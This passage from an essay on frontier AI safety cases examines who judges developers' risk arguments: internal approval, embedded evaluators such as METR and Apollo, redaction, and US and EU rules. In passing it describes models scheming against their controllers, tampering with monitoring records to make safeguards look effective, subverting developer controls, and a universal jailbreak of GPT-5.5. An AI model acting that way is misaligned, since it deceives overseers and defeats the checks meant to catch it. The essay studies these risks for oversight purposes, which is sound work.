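Habli and colleagues similarly object that frontier AI safety cases examine a model's abilities without considering where people will use it. They want an argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded ("BIG"). It should weigh safety against other values such as fairness, connect technical claims to social and engineering ones, and follow established safety practice. For an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, engineers would start with a clinical danger, such as giving a drug that raises blood pressure to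 a patient whose blood pressure is already high. They would then trace that danger back to how they train the model.

Developers can answer some of this. Anthropic's first claim about Opus 4.6 concerned how it trains its models, including its decision not to use very long or real-world tasks that might reward seeking power. Its Risk Reports also cover models it uses only internally, so they are not limited to release decisions. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers understand how a wing's design affects its strength much better than AI researchers understand how training affects a model's goals. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests.

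The complaint about settings is weak for biological weapons, because Anthropic's threat models already specify an attacker and a route, but it is much stronger for sabotage in other organisations. Two of Anthropic's eight routes involve other AI companies and governments, and the company acknowledged in February that it knew less about how others used its models than about how its own staff did.

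The critics do not want developers to abandon their current work. Habli and colleagues call research on dangerous capabilities essential, and Carlucci and colleagues present their methods as an addition to tests of models. A developer could keep its separate arguments for each threat and also write an argument for each premise they share, giving the evidence for that premise and listing every conclusion that depends on it.

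### An inability that depends on oversight

A shared premise can be hard to spot even in an argument about what a model cannot do. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who control it. The company presented it as an inability case, arguing that a model cannot cause severe harm by scheming if it does badly on tests of evading oversight and of understanding its own situation. But being unable to evade oversight makes a model safe only if somebody is overseeing it.

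Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues ran into this problem in August when they reused the case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. They withdrew the case's assumption about oversight and developed a separate argument about how RobotCorp would check the agent's code.

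That argument raised three difficulties about timing. RobotCorp might need too long to respond after detecting a problem. The agent might become more capable during the period the safety case covers. Harmful code might already be running in customers' robots by the time anyone found it. None of these would matter if the agent were unable to write harmful code.

Anthropic's fourth claim about Opus 4.6 has the same form, but Anthropic openly states the condition that the model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult *in the presence of* security and monitoring. A reviewer can test any inability argument by imagining that every safeguard is switched off. If the conclusion no longer holds, the developer is making a mitigation argument and needs evidence that its safeguards work. Barrett and colleagues add that an attack on the systems that produce this evidence can also be a route to harm.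 A model that tampered with the monitoring records could make the safeguards look effective in several arguments at once.

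## Who decides whether the argument is good enough?

For now, the developer mostly decides. Outsiders have gained more access to the evidence during 2026, but they can rarely do more than publish their opinion.

### Approval inside the company

At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and other employees look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic shares the report with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after this decision. The board and the Trust approve it only if marginal risk plays a major role.

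Some rules make it harder to approve a weak argument quietly. Staff with regular clearance can read the unredacted report, and employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it.

About once a year, Anthropic also has an outsider check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The second fault is more serious because it can make a dangerous model look weak, and a reviewer needs technical knowledge to notice it.

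At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and company leadership decides. OpenAI planned this group in the first version of its framework, in 2023. Under the 2025 version, a board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind leaves approval to internal bodies. The February 2025 version of its framework named several, including its AGI Safety Council.

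### When Anthropic needs an outside review

Version 3.0 requires external review of a Risk Report when two conditions hold. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one at the threshold for automated research, and its public version omits so much that a reader could not judge whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition.

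Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold for automated research makes a compulsory review more likely. But the company based that finding on future models, so it could argue that no current model is highly capable.

Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous abilities, including how those tests can mislead. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review cannot have close personal relationships with its staff. The company also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them.

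Reviewers receive a version of the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days that address the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the public redactions are justified. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

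Since April, the trust has been able to request a review, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The approval requirement stops executives from choosing a lenient reviewer on their own. However, according to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested a review of the August report when Anthropic published it.

The review usually starts after the executives have approved the report, so it cannot delay their decision. Anthropic hopes to complete future reviews before the board and the trust consider the report. METR published its reviews of two chapters of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic produces a new report every three to six months, so a two-month review can describe a company that has already changed considerably.

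When METR reviewed the February chapter on automated research, it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. This was enough for METR to find weak steps in the argument, but it still depended on Anthropic to answer honestly. After its first review of this kind, in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

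### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators can look for evidence themselves, so they depend less on the developer's answers. In September, Amodei promised to give outsiders the access that employees have, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

In the negotiations that followed, however, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. This was still their position on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

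Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, company computers and access to its systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the second level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR, at the third level, has similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level by reviewing the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

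OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has the most detailed public terms. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about models working against the company |
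| Data | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Data on agreed models and periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves the employees Apollo can talk to |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
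| If the evaluator disagrees | It can object publicly without revealing the content | It can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |

Some of these details come from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable.

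Apollo's four claims could form part of a safety argument about misaligned models. The claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. But Apollo's work won't show whether OpenAI overlooked a different threat.

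The restrictions on staff are a bigger problem. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the evaluators, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious concern may therefore say nothing. None of the four organisations has access to the company's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

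Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or get OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could still say publicly that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

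The other three agreements are narrower still:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. A broader test of the company's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

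In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He is right that this falls well short of Altman's promise. The agreements can still produce valuable evidence, because outsiders rarely get to examine a developer's unreleased models and training data.

METR's earlier investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, done with the nonprofit Redwood Research, shows why evaluators need time. The two groups planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data.

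The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but said that when drafting and redacting the report, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. A contract that guarantees editorial independence would not remove this pressure, because the developer can still choose different evaluators next time.

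METR has some protection against financial pressure. It is funded by donations and does not accept payment from developers, though they give it free access to models, according to KSL. In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. The same month, it disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen an access key for public models and probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show that the companies' concern about leaks has some basis.

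### What redaction did to METR's November report

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research began before the October agreement and had weaker terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that they depended on unpublished evidence.

The redactions covered METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress, according to Mowshowitz. They also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of the acceleration. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, as shown in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the summary. Even a clear description of some redactions would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

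Readers could not check METR's arithmetic or judge for themselves how to interpret the hidden evidence. METR explained that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the evidence had been clear, but another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

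McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His defence, reproduced by ETV Bharat, was that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. These are good reasons to hide a training method, but weak ones to hide a figure for the overall pace of progress, which reveals little about how to achieve it.

Some outside assessments lose less information to redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The assessment concerned misaligned agents, so its evidence was probably less useful to competitors than evidence about how to speed up research.

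When a developer can't publish its evidence, it could show the evidence to a second evaluator who doesn't know the first one's conclusion. The public would have more reason to trust the result if the two agreed. If they didn't, readers would know that the conclusion depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

### What the law requires

Few rules require a developer to argue that its model is safe enough. The table compares the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, with three American state laws for large developers.

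| Rules | A safety argument | A published policy | Incident reports | An outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes, sent to the EU's AI Office | A summary, where necessary | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No, but a public summary of risk assessments | Yes | Within 15 days | No |
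| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes | Within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | No | Yes | Yes | Every year from 2028 |

The European code comes closest to requiring a safety case. Before a company puts a model on the European market, it must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and how much margin for error it has left. It must also describe what conditions would invalidate this justification and how it decided to go ahead. The AI Office receives the full argument, but the public may see only a summary.

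California's law lets developers choose their own safety standards but requires them to publish and follow those standards. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That rule could discourage a developer from hiding a danger, but it would be hard to apply to borderline statements, such as Anthropic's accurate but misleading claim that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two.

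Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own policy could approve a company with a weak policy. To examine the developer's safety argument as well, the auditor needs access to evidence about the models and enough expertise to disagree with the people who built them.

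Incident reports can reveal failures that a developer would rather keep private, but only after the developer notices them. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped during the eleven months when Anthropic did not know that its biological filters were off on the contractors' platforms.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not explain how evaluators should work. OpenAI presents its November agreements as partly fulfilling this commitment.

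In December, the White House added deadlines. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. They could hire firms that can check procedures but cannot judge claims about a model's abilities.

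Courts may also judge a developer's safety practices after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can require a company to produce internal records that no evaluator has seen, but it usually does so long after the decision to use the model.

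### Can a developer convince itself?

Critics object that a developer can always write an argument that satisfies its own executives. This may not require lying, because staff can choose the more favourable of two reasonable assumptions, stop testing when the result looks good, or revise the argument until the objections stop.

Suppose internal reviewers have a 50% chance of rejecting a faulty argument each time they see it. The drafters can submit it up to three times, rewording it after each rejection without fixing the fault. If the reviewers judge each version independently, the chance that they approve one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A reader of the final report would see only that the argument passed review. Developers should therefore show outside reviewers the earlier drafts and the objections to them. METR's access to a draft of Anthropic's internal review was a useful step toward this.

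Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case where outsiders found a problem but could not check the fix. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards against hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks. AISI could not test that version properly, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. Transformer does not claim that the model was dangerous, but objects to OpenAI assessing its own safeguards.

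The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that developers' frameworks fall short of the standards of mature industries. It is right about who decides. In the industries where safety cases began, a reviewer could treat a system as unsafe until the operator made a convincing argument. Outside reviewers of AI models usually comment after the company has decided, and the company can proceed even if they are unconvinced.

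Giving a regulator that power would not solve the whole problem, because the regulator would have the same uncertain evidence as the developer. But it would have less reason to interpret that evidence favourably, and it could insist on better evidence before release.

Defenders of the current approach reply that publishing the reasoning lets other people find the errors, and there is good evidence that it does. METR found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then revised the chapter, and METR (2026) expected the public version to include the changes. If Anthropic had published only a rating of "very low", METR would have had no argument to correct.

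However, publication is better at exposing faulty reasoning than missing facts. Readers of the August report could see that much of the case about misaligned models depended on a claim about covert capabilities, and Mowshowitz criticised the reasoning built on it. They could not see how close the acceleration of Anthropic's research was to a factor of two, which METR learned only from private data. A public argument would not have revealed that the biological filters were missing either, because the people writing it did not know.

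Outsiders with access to private evidence have also found weaknesses in safeguards. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in March attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from Redwood, also revealed new vulnerabilities. These results are a strong reason to let outsiders test a developer's claims as well as read them.

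Somebody also has to make sure that the developer acts on what evaluators find. A company could promise to delay a release until the evaluator who found a serious flaw has tested the repair, and a law could make that promise binding. AISI needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's earlier safeguards, so a second test might have delayed the release by days rather than months.
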